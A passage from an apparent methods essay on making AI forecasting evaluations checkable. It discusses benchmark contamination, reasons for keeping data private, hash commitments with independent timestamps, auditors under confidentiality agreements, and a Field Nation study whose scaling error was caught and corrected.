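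An outsider can use the samples, aggregation and calibration entries to check how the team got from the model's answers to 78%. The calibration entry also gives the date by which the questions used to fit the correction had resolved, which shows that the team couldn't have fitted it to this outcome.

The stored evidence is necessary for comparing two models, but not for comparing two complete systems in a live test. In a live test, a company could publish each question, forecast and outcome, and disclose whether its system had access to the market price, while keeping its prompts and search provider secret.

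In a backtest, the query times would be later than the forecast date, and the paper would need to report both the date limit on searches and any content filter. Outsiders could also check the stored evidence for information from after the forecast date. The model's training cutoff would matter more too, and giving the source for that cutoff and the model's release date would let readers apply a stricter rule than the paper did.

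### Reasons to keep data private

Publishing a test can make it unreliable for later models, which may train on the questions and answers. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) use private sales data, which don't carry this risk, and a public dataset from Walmart. They can't rule out that some of the models they tested were trained on the Walmart data.

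This argument is weaker for questions about world events. Newspapers report the outcomes, so later models can learn them even if the test stays secret. Secrecy may still reduce a model's memorization of an outcome, since Zhang and Stadie found larger gains when more training articles reported the outcome. But a test that uses only questions from after a model's release avoids this problem whether or not the questions are public.

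Public questions also make it easier to tune a system to the test. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from templates and public data series, so a team could write a separate statistical model for each series. This would be a legitimate way to forecast those series, but the score would be weak evidence of how well the system forecasts elections or wars. New questions in every round don't prevent this if the templates stay the same. A benchmark could keep some of its templates private until all forecasts have been submitted.

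Licences can prevent a team from sharing evidence. Selvam and Ghosh withheld their search results for this reason. Gumus released the questions and most transcripts from the medical test but removed the abstracts of the reviews. The software downloads the abstracts when somebody runs it, which works only as long as the websites provide the same text.

Commercial value is another reason to withhold details. A forecast that disagrees with the market is worth money to a trading firm only while other traders don't have it. Disclosing the prompts and choice of search provider might also help competitors build a similar system. Pollett and colleagues accept intellectual property as a valid reason to withhold code, along with the fear that others will misuse a model they don't understand.

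These reasons don't justify withholding everything. A forecast loses most of its trading value once the question resolves. Bridgewater's 498 ForecastBench forecasts are about public questions with known outcomes, so releasing them would harm the firm much less than releasing its code. Competitors might learn something about the system's weaknesses, but outsiders could recompute the score and compare the system with others question by question.

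### Ways to check a private system

A team can prove that it made a forecast before the outcome was known, without revealing the forecast early. It computes a hash of the forecast file, the kind of fingerprint that OracleProto uses for its files, and posts the hash on a public site that records the time. After the question resolves, the team releases the file. Anyone can then compute the hash again, and a match shows that the team hasn't changed the forecast.

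The file should also contain a long random string. Otherwise, an outsider who knew the format could compute the hashes for every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The timestamp must come from an independent service, because a team can set the clock on its own computer to any date.

Gumus used hashes to lock 52 answers before doctors grade them, so nobody can swap in better answers once the grades are known. Public file histories can serve a similar purpose when forecasts don't need to stay secret. Kerr and colleagues stored forecasts as files partly because version-control software records when each team submitted them.

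Even with hashes, a team can choose its best result afterwards by posting hashes for 20 versions of a system and later revealing only the most accurate one. To prevent this, the team has to announce its official entry in advance or release all 20 versions. ForecastBench doesn't need hashes because it collects and publishes the forecasts itself.

Delayed release suits data that lose their value with time. A trading firm could publish its forecasts once all the questions had resolved, and a benchmark could release old questions when it introduces new ones. If the release comes after the developer has withdrawn the model, however, outsiders can recompute the score but can't rerun the system. The team should save the search results at the time of the forecast, even if it plans to release them much later.

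Some information, such as licensed articles or the names of search providers, may never become public, but an independent auditor could examine it under a confidentiality agreement. For *AIA Forecaster*, the auditor could recompute the main score, count the MarketLiquid questions where early resolution revealed the answer, and run the complete system with Search-B. The auditor's report wouldn't need to name either provider. Readers would have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, so the auditor should publish the tests, the number of records examined, and a list of anything the company refused to provide.

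Islam and Mohammed tried another approach at their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians. They compared 24 methods for forecasting customers' monthly spending, using data on 1,887 customers. These were mostly statistical methods and models built for time series, not language models answering questions. The company kept the data private but released the evaluation rules, the scoring code and a program that generates artificial data.

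Their main finding was that the choice of what to forecast could reverse the ranking of methods. The company's own method, which adjusts last year's figure for recent growth, ranked second of 19 at forecasting total spending but 23rd of 25 at forecasting individual customers. They ran the same evaluation on the public Walmart data with seven simpler methods. A version of the company's method came first for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores.

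Outsiders can repeat the Walmart test to confirm that this reversal isn't unique to Field Nation, but they can't confirm Field Nation's rankings this way because the test used different data and fewer methods. A company with a private forecasting benchmark could allow a similar check by releasing its scoring code and running its whole procedure on a public question set, though outsiders would still have to take its private score on trust.

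An error in the Field Nation study shows the risk of publishing results that outsiders cannot recompute. The company picks a forecasting method for each customer automatically, and in the first analysis this appeared much worse than always using its standard method. Islam and Mohammed then noticed, and reported, that they had divided the errors of the two approaches by different quantities. With the correct scaling, automatic selection was 23.5% better than the standard method. If they had missed the mistake, a careful reader might have spotted it in the released code, but nobody outside the company could have recomputed the result.
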